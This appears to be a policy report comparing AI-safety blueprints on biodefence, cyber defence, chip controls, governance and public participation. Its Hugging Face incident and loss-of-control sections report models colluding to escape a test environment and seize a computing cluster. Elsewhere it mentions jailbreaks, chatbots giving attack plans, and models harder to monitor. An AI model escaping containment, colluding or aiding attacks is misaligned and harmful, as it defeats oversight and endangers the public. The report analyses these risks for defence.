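Anthropic's other main proposal for prevention is to extend enforceable safety rules to privately funded laboratories. Many US rules on risky research apply only to institutions that take federal money. The main exception is the Select Agent Program, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department, which covers listed pathogens regardless of who funds the work. It already requires background checks on staff, so part of what Anthropic proposes is in place. The remaining gap is privately funded work on unlisted organisms, including new ones that a laboratory creates.

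### Detecting an unknown pathogen

An ordinary laboratory test detects a genetic sequence that its designers chose in advance, so it can't find a pathogen nobody has described. In January 2020, laboratories outside China could not design a test for the new coronavirus until Chinese scientists published its genome.

*Metagenomic sequencing* avoids this problem by reading all the genetic material in a sample. A laboratory that sequenced an airport's sewage every week might notice an unfamiliar virus doubling every few days. The CDC already collects samples from travellers, wastewater and clinics. IFP proposes that it add metagenomic sequencing to these networks for $80 million a year, one of the few cost figures in any of the plans.

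Deciding when to act is harder. Sewage contains many harmless organisms, so officials would face false alarms, and a slow-growing outbreak might look like noise for weeks. IFP suggests that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, keep funding AI tools to sort through the data. Anthropic also proposes forensic teams that could establish who made a pathogen, in the hope of deterring governments that might otherwise expect to escape blame.

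### Masks, air and vaccines

Essential workers need protection from a spreading pathogen before a vaccine exists. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) runs the Strategic National Stockpile for this purpose. In March 2020, the stockpile held about 1% of the masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. The government had used much of its respirator supply in the 2009 flu pandemic and had not fully replaced it.

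Anthropic prefers reusable respirators, which a nurse or power-station operator can clean and wear for months. They take up less storage space per worker than disposable masks, and hospitals that use them don't depend on weekly deliveries. IFP asks Congress to fund the stockpile steadily, since funding tends to arrive after a disaster and run out a few years later.

Cleaner indoor air would protect people who had no warning. Filters and ventilation already help. IFP also wants HHS to fund large trials of glycol vapours, which inactivate airborne germs, and far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that kills them and appears to be safer for people than ordinary germicidal lamps. If the trials succeeded, HHS would recommend changes to Standard 241, a voluntary engineering standard for controlling infection in buildings, and Congress would subsidise installation. Trials should come first because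 equipping schools and hospitals across the country would cost far more than any other item on the list.

For vaccines and drugs, Anthropic proposes adaptable production methods and clinical trial plans agreed in advance. IFP wants the government to pay manufacturers to keep factories ready, and wants the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of HHS, to promise to buy antivirals that work against many viruses. That promise would give companies a buyer for drugs they might never sell in normal times. HHS moved in the other direction in August 2025, when it wound down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA is among the fastest ways to make a vaccine against a new virus.

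### From a reported flaw to an installed patch

Most cybersecurity defences depend on fixing software flaws before attackers can exploit them. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a doctrine that Estonian officials wrote with companies and academics, says the time between a flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it has fallen from months to days, and sometimes hours.

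The Log4Shell flaw shows how many people have to act in that time. It was in Log4j, a free tool that volunteers maintained and programmers had built into thousands of products. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it to the volunteers on 24 November 2021. They confirmed it and began writing a fix, but details leaked on 9 December, a day before they released the first corrected version. The internet company Cloudflare later found signs of attacks as early as 1 December.

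The fix protected a system only once it was installed there. The first version was incomplete, so the volunteers had to issue further ones. Every company that had built Log4j into a product then had to update the product. A hospital had to find which of its systems contained the tool, test the updates in case they broke something, and install them, perhaps at night when fewer patients depended on the machines. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, gave other agencies until 23 December. According to a federal review the next year, one Cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the response, and vulnerable copies were likely to remain in use for a decade or longer.

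Anthropic wants Congress to fund CISA and its partners to handle 10 to 100 times today's volume of reports, each in under seven days, but does not say which reports it is counting. The public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which CISA funds, is a reasonable guide to the scale, having grown by about 48,000 entries in 2025.

| Volume | Reports a year | Reports a day | Open at any time, if each takes seven days |
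|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48,000 | 130 | 920 |
| Ten times | 480,000 | 1,300 | 9,200 |
| A hundred times | 4.8 million | 13,000 | 92,000 |

The present system already struggles with the figures in the lowest row. In 2024 NIST, which adds technical details to entries in the CVE catalogue, built up a backlog of more than 10,000 entries. The catalogue itself nearly lost its funding in April 2025, before CISA extended the operator's contract at the last moment.

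It is also unclear when Anthropic's seven days would end. If they ended when CISA had checked a report and passed it to the right people, AI could do much of the work and the target might be realistic. If they ended when a fix was ready, meeting the target would depend on volunteers whom CISA does not employ. Log4j's first fix took 16 days. A seven-day fix would have been ready by 1 December, about when the attacks began, and the hospital would still have had to install it. Anthropic separately proposes binding installation schedules for operators of critical infrastructure, which would take account of how often each sector can safely interrupt its systems.

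Funding software maintainers may achieve more than funding the search for flaws, because more reports of flaws will not help if many are wrong. In January 2026, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after receiving too many worthless reports written with AI.

IFP proposes "Operation Patchlight", a three-year national effort in which AI companies, maintainers and industry would find and fix flaws in open-source code together, with free computing for defenders. It also proposes "The Great Refactor", which would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents common errors in handling memory. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70% of the serious flaws in some of their largest products to such errors. The translation would remove whole classes of flaws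 instead of fixing them one by one, but it could introduce new mistakes, and maintainers would have to agree to take over code they had not written.

### Small utilities, hospitals and power grids

Murray argues in *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks* that organisations should know what they own, which systems are exposed and how to patch them before they buy AI defences. Many small operators can't do this. For example, the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and many have no security staff.

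Anthropic proposes sending engineers to these operators and paying for regional centres that would monitor several of them at once. Suppose one engineer could look after 20 water systems and cost $200,000 a year. Covering every water system would take 2,500 engineers and $500 million a year, and helping hospitals and schools would add to that. Congress is considering much smaller increases. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in 2027, an increase of $77 million or 3%. They also proposed a cybersecurity adviser for each state and territory, and more than $60 million for hiring, which CISA needs after losing roughly a third of its staff in 2025.

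Trump's June 2026 order is a step in the same direction. It set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and it promotes defensive AI for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, The Cipher Brief reports. Legal authority is a separate problem. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make states check the cybersecurity of water systems, but it withdrew the requirement after several states and water associations sued.

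Small operators could also hire a security company to run AI tools for them. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* identifies this arrangement as a central part of OpenAI's approach. It is more practical than having a village water board supervise a frontier model. But a security company can log in to all its clients' systems, so an attacker who breaks into the company may reach all of them. IFP therefore wants such companies to receive extra protection.

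Some cyberattacks destroy equipment as well as data. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine and then overwrote the software in devices that controlled substations remotely. Engineers restored power within hours by operating switches by hand, but they could not simply reinstall the damaged devices' software. Anthropic proposes a national reserve of the equipment that utilities would need after such an attack, including protective relays, which disconnect a line when there is a fault, and the small computers that run pumps and switches.

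The Energy Department would be the natural agency to run a reserve of control devices for the grid. In 2017 it advised Congress to rely on industry programmes for spare transformers instead of a government reserve. Control devices are smaller and cheaper to stock than transformers, but utilities use many incompatible models, so a sensible reserve would start with the most widely used ones.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's second blueprint

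OpenAI's October proposals grew out of the Hugging Face incident, in which several instances of unreleased models worked together to escape their test environment and take over a computing cluster. Human attackers have chained together software flaws and login credentials for decades, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the agents did the same, according to Business Standard's *Another AI open letter arrives, but this one is different*.

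The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. A victim may therefore be the first to notice that a model has escaped, and will need someone to call who can trace the attack.

In its second blueprint, OpenAI proposes that governments place security duties on four groups: developers, services that host and run models, organisations that offer AI products, and users. As a hypothetical example, a developer might have to isolate its test machines from the internet, and a hosting service might have to watch for customers using a model to attack others. A bank that deployed an AI agent would limit what the agent could access, and the bank's staff would protect their passwords.

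Duties on hosting services are the most useful addition to the earlier plans. A Chinese developer may ignore American law, but many users of its open-weight model will rent computers from a company that must obey it. The duties still wouldn't cover people who run the model on their own machines.

OpenAI's claim that defenders now have a temporary advantage is more doubtful. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* reports that an expert consultation by the US National Academies concluded that AI is likely to favour attackers in the near term, because it reduces the time and skill they need. The experts were more hopeful about the long term. OpenAI may be right about the few organisations that have its best models and enough staff to act on what the models find. The National Academies' conclusion seems to better fit a small hospital, which cannot install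 patches as fast as attackers can find flaws.

Both accounts support acting quickly, but legislation is slow. The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill of 22 October, would have NIST convene AI companies and infrastructure operators to write voluntary standards for defensive AI. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that NIST would have 180 days to set up the group and another year to publish the standards. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, they might not appear until late August 2028. IFP estimates that AI cyber capabilities double about every five months. At that rate, they would grow roughly twelvefold over those 18 months.

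### Refusing to use unevaluated models

OpenAI proposes banning unevaluated systems from government devices and barring agencies that work in sensitive areas from buying products that rely on unevaluated models. A system would need a "recognized safety evaluation" of the whole product as installed, including its safeguards, so a safe model connected to a badly designed product would not automatically qualify.

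As written, the rule would require a system to be evaluated but not to pass the evaluation. OpenAI also does not say who would recognise the evaluations. The White House Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, could settle both points without a new law by defining a minimum result for each kind of use.

The CHINA FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, would instead exclude models by nationality. It would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. A ban is easier to enforce than a testing requirement, and it addresses the fear that a developer has hidden harmful behaviour that a test might miss. But it would not address unsafe American models. An agency could require a test for every model and add restrictions for developers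 under a hostile government's control.

### Chips and public computing

Export controls are meant to give defenders more time. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but American developers have access to only about 10 times as much as Chinese developers, because Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent foreign chips. IFP thinks tighter controls could raise this advantage to well over 100 times and add several months to the current eight-month lead.

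IFP would add perhaps seven months by stopping *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. The figure is an industry estimate, and American AI companies have a strong interest in it.

The government's policy on chips has been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip. On 16 November, however, the department issued an interim rule against renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. According to IFP, the White House says the developer of Kimi K3 trained that model on rented chips in Thailand.

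A longer lead makes a hospital safer only if someone uses the time to improve its defences. The National Academies' experts similarly think that restricting access to the best models can gain time but matters less in the long run than resilient systems. If Congress tightened controls but left CISA's budget almost unchanged, it would gain time but provide little extra money for improving defences.

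OpenAI also wants public investment in computing, so that the government can evaluate and run frontier models in an emergency. IFP more specifically proposes a data centre secure enough to protect models from foreign intelligence services. It cites estimates by RAND, a research organisation, that a trial version would cost $37 million to $50 million and a full one $277 million to $345 million. Testers could also use the centre for dangerous experiments, with less risk that a model would escape as OpenAI's did.

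### Sharing information about threats

A company that discovers a new way to bypass its models' safeguards should warn its competitors, since the same method may work on their models. Its lawyers may object because antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, and because a warning might reveal customers' data or give someone grounds to sue.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a hostile server. Congress let the act lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025. The act was written for ordinary hacking, so it may not cover a prompt that gets a model to explain how to culture a pathogen. Anthropic proposes extending the protection to information about biological threats, jailbreaks and how companies vet customers. OpenAI proposes covering evaluation methods and lessons from incidents.

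The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, now before Congress, would offer such a protection by letting a company argue in court that its sharing was lawful. But IFP warns that the company might have to hand over documents for months before a judge considered that argument. IFP recommends amending the bill to direct judges to dismiss such cases promptly.

A broad protection for information sharing could also hide collusion. Developers who discuss how they vet customers can warn each other about a criminal, but they could also agree to refuse service to a start-up that competes with them. Congress could reduce this risk by protecting only information about specific threats and requiring companies to give the government a copy of whatever they share.

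### Exercises and emergency plans

Officials will respond badly to an AI emergency if they have never worked together before. CISA ran two exercises on AI security incidents with companies in 2024 and published a guide to cooperation in January 2025. OpenAI proposes "model-containment playbooks", and Anthropic wants live drills for severe biological attacks. Lau and colleagues report that members of a new House caucus on AI safety plan to use their contacts in industry and intelligence to assess incidents quickly.

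Exercises are useful only if someone acts on the results. In 2019 HHS led Crimson Contagion, a large exercise simulating a flu pandemic that began in China. Officials found that agencies were confused about who was in charge and that the country could not make enough protective equipment. Both problems recurred when COVID-19 arrived a few months later. Anthropic's proposal to review major biological incidents and set legal deadlines for correcting what went wrong is therefore one of its better ideas. Congress could apply the same deadlines to problems found in exercises.

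### The Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations

IFP's proposals on biology, cyber defence and chips are among 23 recommendations it wrote in response to the AI employees' call to pace automated research. Fist and colleagues call the recommendations "low-regret", meaning each should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research proves less dangerous than people fear.

| Area | Number | Main proposals |
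|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Publish information about automated research; require reports on its risks and incidents |
| Government capacity | 3 | Fund CAISI; divide roles between agencies; improve intelligence on foreign AI |
| Risk management | 1 | Guidelines from CAISI for rapid gains in capability |
| Verification | 6 | A consortium, test equipment, prizes, a model data centre, research programmes and intelligence on computing |
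| Resilience | 2 | Cyber and biological defence |
| The US lead | 7 | Controls on chips and chip-making tools; protection from copying and theft; electricity and data centres |
| International cooperation | 2 | Talks with China; joint work between AI institutes |

*Verification* means checking how someone else uses their AI chips without seeing their secrets. If the United States and China agreed to limit automated research, each would want proof that the other was complying. An inspector might rerun a small sample of a data centre's calculations, or measure its electricity use to tell whether it was training a model or serving customers. None of these methods is ready, and IFP says barely 50 people work on the problem worldwide. Its proposed consortium would lend researchers expensive equipment and pay prizes to teams that caught others cheating in mock agreements.

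The low-regret test suits some recommendations better than others. Respirators would be valuable in a pandemic that had nothing to do with AI. Faster approval for data centres could bring economic benefits, but it could also speed up the research that IFP wants the government to prepare for.

### Loss of control is the least developed part

None of the plans sets out a programme for responding to an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. Anthropic acknowledges that this work is "less mature" than its biological and cyber proposals. It describes detecting such systems and building the means to contain or shut them down as promising directions, but it lists no measures and doesn't assign the work to an agency. OpenAI asks agencies to study whether containment plans are feasible.

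In the Hugging Face incident, the models were running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them. If a model instead copied itself to machines it had rented from three cloud companies in different countries, someone would have to recognise the copies among millions of legitimate programs. They would also have to persuade each company to switch off its copies at almost the same time, before any could move. In the United States, CISA, the FBI or the NSA might take charge, but no plan specifies which agency would.

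People also disagree about how useful a shutdown mechanism would be. OpenAI backed a requirement for "effective shutdown controls" in an October letter to California's governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The article also reports that in November, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called technical kill switches redundant. A developer can already turn off its own servers, so a legal requirement may add little if the model runs only there. If copies are running elsewhere, a switch held by the developer would not reach them.

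In a letter to the administration, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged agencies to test more rigorously whether models can escape from closed environments, according to Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. A practical next step would be an exercise in which cloud companies and agencies tried to find and stop a harmless program that behaved like an escaped model. It would cost little and would show whether anyone had the authority and contacts to find and stop a real one.

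### Missing budgets and priorities

Anthropic's programme contains 28 biological and cyber measures, without budgets or a ranking. Anthropic acknowledges that they are "priorities and directions rather than finished policy designs", but a government can't carry out all 28 at once with its existing staff. OpenAI's list is shorter but also lacks budget figures. IFP does better, though it also gives no cost for its largest items.

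| Measure | Likely lead agency | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | OSTP, then a regulator | None |
| Early warning of new pathogens | CDC | $80 million a year |
| Respirators and medical supplies | HHS | None |
| Handling 10 to 100 times more vulnerability reports | CISA | None |
| Engineers for small utilities | CISA | None |
| Reserve of control hardware | Energy Department | None |
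| Secure data centre | Defense Department, with the NSA and CAISI | $37 million to $345 million |

Raieste and colleagues offer a better starting point in their first policy, which is to designate a "minimum viable state", the services that must not fail. They aim to stop attacks from being decisive rather than prevent every attack. The lead author works for Nortal, a company that sells digital services to governments. A small country has to set priorities this way, but the method would suit the United States too. Officials could put electricity, water, hospitals and payments first, and postpone anything that does not protect them.

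It also makes sense to rank measures by how long they take. Screening rules could take effect within months. Stockpiles and replacement equipment take years, as Anthropic points out, so the government would have to order them before it knew whether it needed them. Both should rank above research into entirely new kinds of computer security, which may be valuable but will not help soon.

### Costs for developers and taxpayers

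If AI companies' products make attacks easier, taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay for the defences. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter on cyber defence in 2026. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* lists Hugging Face among the signatories. The signatories ask governments for more funding, but also say that frontier developers should give poorer defenders access to models, money and training, according to the Turkish news report *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft ve Amazon gibi şirketler yapay zekaya yönelik ortak çağrı* in Cumhuriyet.

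OpenAI's *Daybreak* announces $1 billion in credits for defenders, more than 12 times the proposed increase in CISA's budget. But the credits cost OpenAI less than their face value and pay only for its services, so a water utility couldn't use them to hire an engineer to replace old equipment. They may also create paying customers for OpenAI once they run out.

Public funding makes sense for some of the programme, because natural pandemics and badly written software existed before frontier AI and everyone benefits from cleaner air. It is harder to justify asking taxpayers to pay for protection against the extra risk that new models create, so Congress could charge developers a fee for that part. If five companies split the $80 million cost of the CDC's early-warning system equally, each would pay $16 million, or 0.16% of revenue for a company that earned $10 billion. The fees should go to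 the Treasury rather than directly to the agencies, so that no agency depends on developers for its budget.

### Commercial and geopolitical aims

Some of the measures would also help the companies that propose them. OpenAI, which sells advanced AI to government, suggests that government should use it for defence. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, describes how the company opened special versions of its models, with fewer guardrails, to vetted federal, state and local offices. Baker argues that defence should not be reserved for the biggest and richest companies. Anthropic instead gave Mythos to a small consortium because it feared that wider access would help attackers. Each company's view of safety fits how it does business, so officials should ask independent testers which approach leaves fewer systems vulnerable.

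The purchasing ban would favour developers that already work with government testers, and an antitrust exemption would benefit companies large enough to be invited to share information. Export controls openly serve a geopolitical aim. OpenAI calls American leadership in computing "a frontier safety strategy", and seven of IFP's 23 recommendations concern the US lead, compared with two on resilience.

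A measure can be right even if the motives behind it are mixed. Slowing the spread of dangerous models would help defenders in every country, including those with no AI industry. But money and political attention are limited, and measures backed by a powerful industry are more likely to pass. House leaders from both parties already support chip restrictions. Respirators and spare relays have no comparable support, although they would be useful whether the next emergency was caused by an American model, a Chinese model or something other than AI.

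## How democratic are blueprints written by companies and experts?

OpenAI writes in its June blueprint that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules for frontier AI. It adds that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace of development. The word "alone" still allows companies a large role in setting those rules. Khan replies that policymakers will have to develop their own proposals, because a government that only ratifies what companies suggest is not letting society choose its course.

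Whether a plan is democratic depends on who writes the standards, who sees the evidence, who can contest decisions, and who can remove the decision-makers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | CAISI, working with developers | Mostly developers, in their own frameworks | Regulator, after hearing developers |
| What the public sees | Redacted reports and CAISI's findings | Risk reports and evaluators' reviews | Frameworks, risk reports and some summaries |
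| Who gets an express right to go to court | Nobody | Developers | Developers, over emergency orders |
| Who normally decides on a release | Company | Company | Company, within federal standards |

### Who has a say under each plan

Of the three plans, ARI's gives a public body the most control over standards. Developers would contribute their knowledge, but ARI insists that "input is different from authorship". Ordinary citizens have almost no place in any of the plans. Anthropic would have an agency hear from civil society when it reviews which developers the law covers. OpenAI and ARI list companies, officials and researchers as those who should help develop standards.

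The public would learn least about automated research. OpenAI's proposal would send assessors' findings on it to CAISI, while ARI's would keep most of the filings confidential and publish a yearly aggregate. Suppose four developers each give AI agents 20% of their research computing and a fifth gives them 90%. The published average would be 34%, which would not reveal the fifth company's figure. Congress could still find out, because an exemption from public-records law does not let an agency withhold documents from a congressional committee.

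Anthropic's and ARI's blueprints protect a developer whose model the government blocks, but neither expressly gives anyone a right to challenge the government's failure to block a model. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, suggests letting citizens sue to enforce the rules, as US environmental laws do. Those laws usually let residents sue a polluter after giving notice, or sue an agency that has missed a mandatory deadline. This would be harder for AI because federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own, and a small chance of a catastrophe that would affect everyone may not count. Such suits would work best against clear failures, such as an unpublished safety framework, and even then only if Congress gave someone a right to the missing information.

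Voters cannot remove the chief executive of OpenAI as they can a president who appoints a poor regulator. This matters most under OpenAI's own plan, which would let the company release a model against CAISI's advice. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court now lets the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. That makes regulators more answerable to an elected president, but also easier for him to punish for inconvenient findings.

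### Regulatory capture through measurement

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. This can happen without bribery when an agency has few experts and adopts the industry's methods because it has no others. Kornbluh compares CAISI's budget of about $10 million with the $2.1 billion a year the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs.

Khan's strongest criticism of OpenAI's blueprint is that whoever defines the measurements decides what the law means. "A neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime," she writes. Suppose Congress required extra safeguards once AI did most of a company's research. At one company, AI agents use 70% of the research computing, but people choose 80% of the experiments. The law would apply if the regulator measured computing use, but not if it measured who chooses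 the experiments. Both measures are reasonable, so a company that helped pick one could avoid the requirement without lobbying Congress.

She also thinks that a prestigious CAISI using industry's methods would be worse than a more modest body, because it would make a company's preference look like the government's judgement. She warns that presenting a complete plan as urgent makes Congress more likely to adopt it instead of taking the time to hear from everyone affected.

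The companies can fairly reply that much of the expertise is inside the firms, as Khan accepts, and that a regulator that refused to hear them would write worse tests. Some of the proposals would also restrict the companies that wrote them. Anthropic's would let an agency seek to stop Anthropic's own releases. That is hard to explain as simple self-interest, although the same rules would bind its competitors, and a large company can more easily afford to comply.

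OpenAI can also point out that elected legislators passed the state laws it wants to build on. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, presents those laws as part of "a democratic vision for AI" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. His argument has some merit, but OpenAI then wants Congress to stop the same legislatures from going further on frontier safety.

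Congress also has alternatives to the company drafts. Kornbluh lists several from elected politicians, including a bill by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs that would have the government assign testers to check models before release or broad internal use. She also describes a framework by Senator Mark Kelly that closely matches *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the proposal published without a sponsor's name, so that proposal is probably Kelly's.

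### Jobs, privacy and discrimination

All three plans focus on catastrophic harm. Khan calls this narrow definition of safety the most consequential framing choice in OpenAI's document. It leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which prompted most existing AI regulation and impose continuing costs on companies that sell AI products. She considers the choice defensible, because the worst harms deserve special attention, but also convenient for developers.

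A law does not have to cover everything, and a regulator responsible for both bioweapons and biased hiring software might do neither job well. Leaving some problems out is harmless if other laws deal with them. Anthropic's plan goes furthest to protect those laws, because it would limit preemption to specific frontier functions and resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. Amodei published a separate policy framework on job displacement in June. OpenAI says states should stay free to legislate beyond frontier safety, but its examples are youth protection, energy and the environment, and AI education.

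Laws on everyday harms are under pressure. MacCleery reports that Colorado removed a duty of care, a ban on algorithmic discrimination and a requirement for impact assessments from its AI act. A federal law on catastrophic risks would not replace these protections.

### Lobbying and election spending

According to MacCleery, more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken the Colorado act, in a state with 100 legislators. They did not all work for frontier developers, since many kinds of business use the software that the act covered.

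Leading the Future is the best-known industry group in federal elections. It is a *super PAC*, so it may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

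Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former congressman, helped to found the Public First network while he was president of ARI. The one plan from outside the industry therefore came from a group whose president had political ties to a developer. Anthropic's gift did not go to ARI, however, and it does not show that the company influenced ARI's blueprint.

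The full cost of the 2026 campaign is harder to establish. Super PACs had until 3 December to report what they spent in the campaign's last weeks, and non-profits such as Public First Action do not have to name most of their donors. Companies must report their federal lobbying costs every quarter and list the bills they discussed. They do not have to say which side they took, so a citizen can find out that a company lobbied on the FRONTIER Act but not whether it wanted the act stronger or weaker.

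Well-funded lobbying does not always succeed. Large technology companies supported the moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate dropped it almost unanimously. Lobbying may be more effective on technical details that few voters follow, such as the definition of an incident.

### What opinion polls can and cannot settle

Americans favour regulation. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. Given a choice, 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. This is probably the source of Wiblin's statement that four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development. He also says that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, but he does not name the pollster or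 give the question.

In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. But 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

These surveys predate Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face incident, so opinion may have shifted since. They also do not settle most disputes between the blueprints. A respondent who told Gallup she preferred rules could support OpenAI's plan, ARI's plan or a ban on superintelligence. Gallup did not say how much slower development would be, and people might accept a delay of three months but not ten years. Pew's results on confidence make the choice between public examiners and private auditors harder, because people distrust both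 government and industry.

Polls can show where experts' priorities differ from the public's. Pew also surveyed about 1,000 AI experts, and 39% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 64% of the public. A plan written by experts alone might well give jobs too little attention.

The November elections are similarly hard to interpret. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports the view that voters used them to express that they were "unhappy about AI". Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing to the Democrats. The results give Congress a reason to act on AI, but they don't give it a mandate for a particular threshold or regulator.

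### Giving Congress its own experts

Members of Congress need staff who can challenge what companies and the executive branch tell them. Wiblin suggests asking OpenAI about its claim that *looped transformers* did little to make its models harder to monitor. These transformers pass information through the same layers several times, so they may do more reasoning without writing it out. A committee could subpoena OpenAI's experiments, but it would need someone who could tell whether they supported the claim.

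The Office of Technology Assessment once did this work. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, which concluded that a near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles was too unlikely to be the basis of policy. The Defense Department, which was pursuing such a defence, asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office refused. An AI office with the same independence could tell Congress when CAISI or a company had exaggerated.

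In its last full year, the office had about 140 staff and cost about $22 million, more than twice CAISI's annual appropriation even before adjusting for inflation. Critics said its studies took too long, often more than a year. A revived office would have to publish short notes within weeks, because a study of a frontier model could be out of date before it was finished.

Congress could also expand the Government Accountability Office, which has had a technology assessment team since 2019. According to Kornbluh, the office reported in November 2026 on a test in which its investigators pretended to be planning a bombing and an attack on the power grid. Four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, each gave them workable plans in under 12 hours. The investigators did not need the companies' cooperation, but they could not test models that companies had not released.

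### A commission on AI

A temporary commission could start work sooner than a permanent office. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes one that would report within six months. It would have congressional leaders, former officials, independent experts, public interest groups and companies, including AI developers, as members. Baird was a senior adviser to President Biden's commerce secretary. She would have the commission answer four questions:

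1. What should the federal government do, and what abilities does it need to build?
2. What are the duties of those who develop and use AI, and how should the government enforce them?
3. How should companies, agencies and allies share information about risks?
4. Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Baird's main precedent is the 9/11 Commission, whose recommendations led to a major reform of the intelligence agencies in 2004. That commission took about 20 months, and the law that created it barred serving officials from membership. Baird's proposed commission would have much less time and would include serving politicians and the companies whose duties it would define.

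The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, is a closer parallel. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It met largely in private until a privacy group sued and a federal judge ruled in 2020 that it had to open its meetings. Congress could avoid repeating this by having developers testify instead of vote and by requiring public hearings from the start.

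Baird wants the work to be ready for the new Congress by spring. If that Congress created the commission on 1 February 2027, a report due in six months would not arrive until 1 August. She would require embedded reviewers and government safety reviews straight away. This is sensible because legislators could otherwise use the commission as an excuse to wait.

### Citizens' assemblies

Ordinary people could also take part directly. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years. After three months of training, they would choose three model *constitutions*, the documents that set out the values a developer trains into its models. Candidates could come from laboratories, research organisations or petitions with at least 100,000 signatures. A developer could ignore the council's choices, but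 it would lose access to federal contracts that required one of the chosen constitutions.

Frazier contrasts this with Facebook's attempt to let users vote on its policies, which failed because turnout was low. In the last vote, in 2012, about 669,000 people took part and 88% opposed the company's changes. The result would have bound Facebook only if 30% of its roughly one billion users had voted, so the company made the changes anyway. A randomly selected council avoids the turnout problem because its members agree to serve and have time to study the subject.

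Citizens' assemblies have had mixed effects. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and 64% of its members favoured allowing it for any reason. The next year 66% of voters voted to repeal the constitutional ban. The assembly showed politicians that reform was possible, though public opinion was already moving towards it. In France, an assembly of 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate policy. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government and parliament weakened or dropped many. Assemblies seem to matter most when a government has committed in advance to a specific next step, such as a referendum.

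In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Only about half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. A model trained on the public's principles performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and showed less social bias. The experiment suggests that public input need not make a model worse, but Anthropic ran it and was free to ignore the result.

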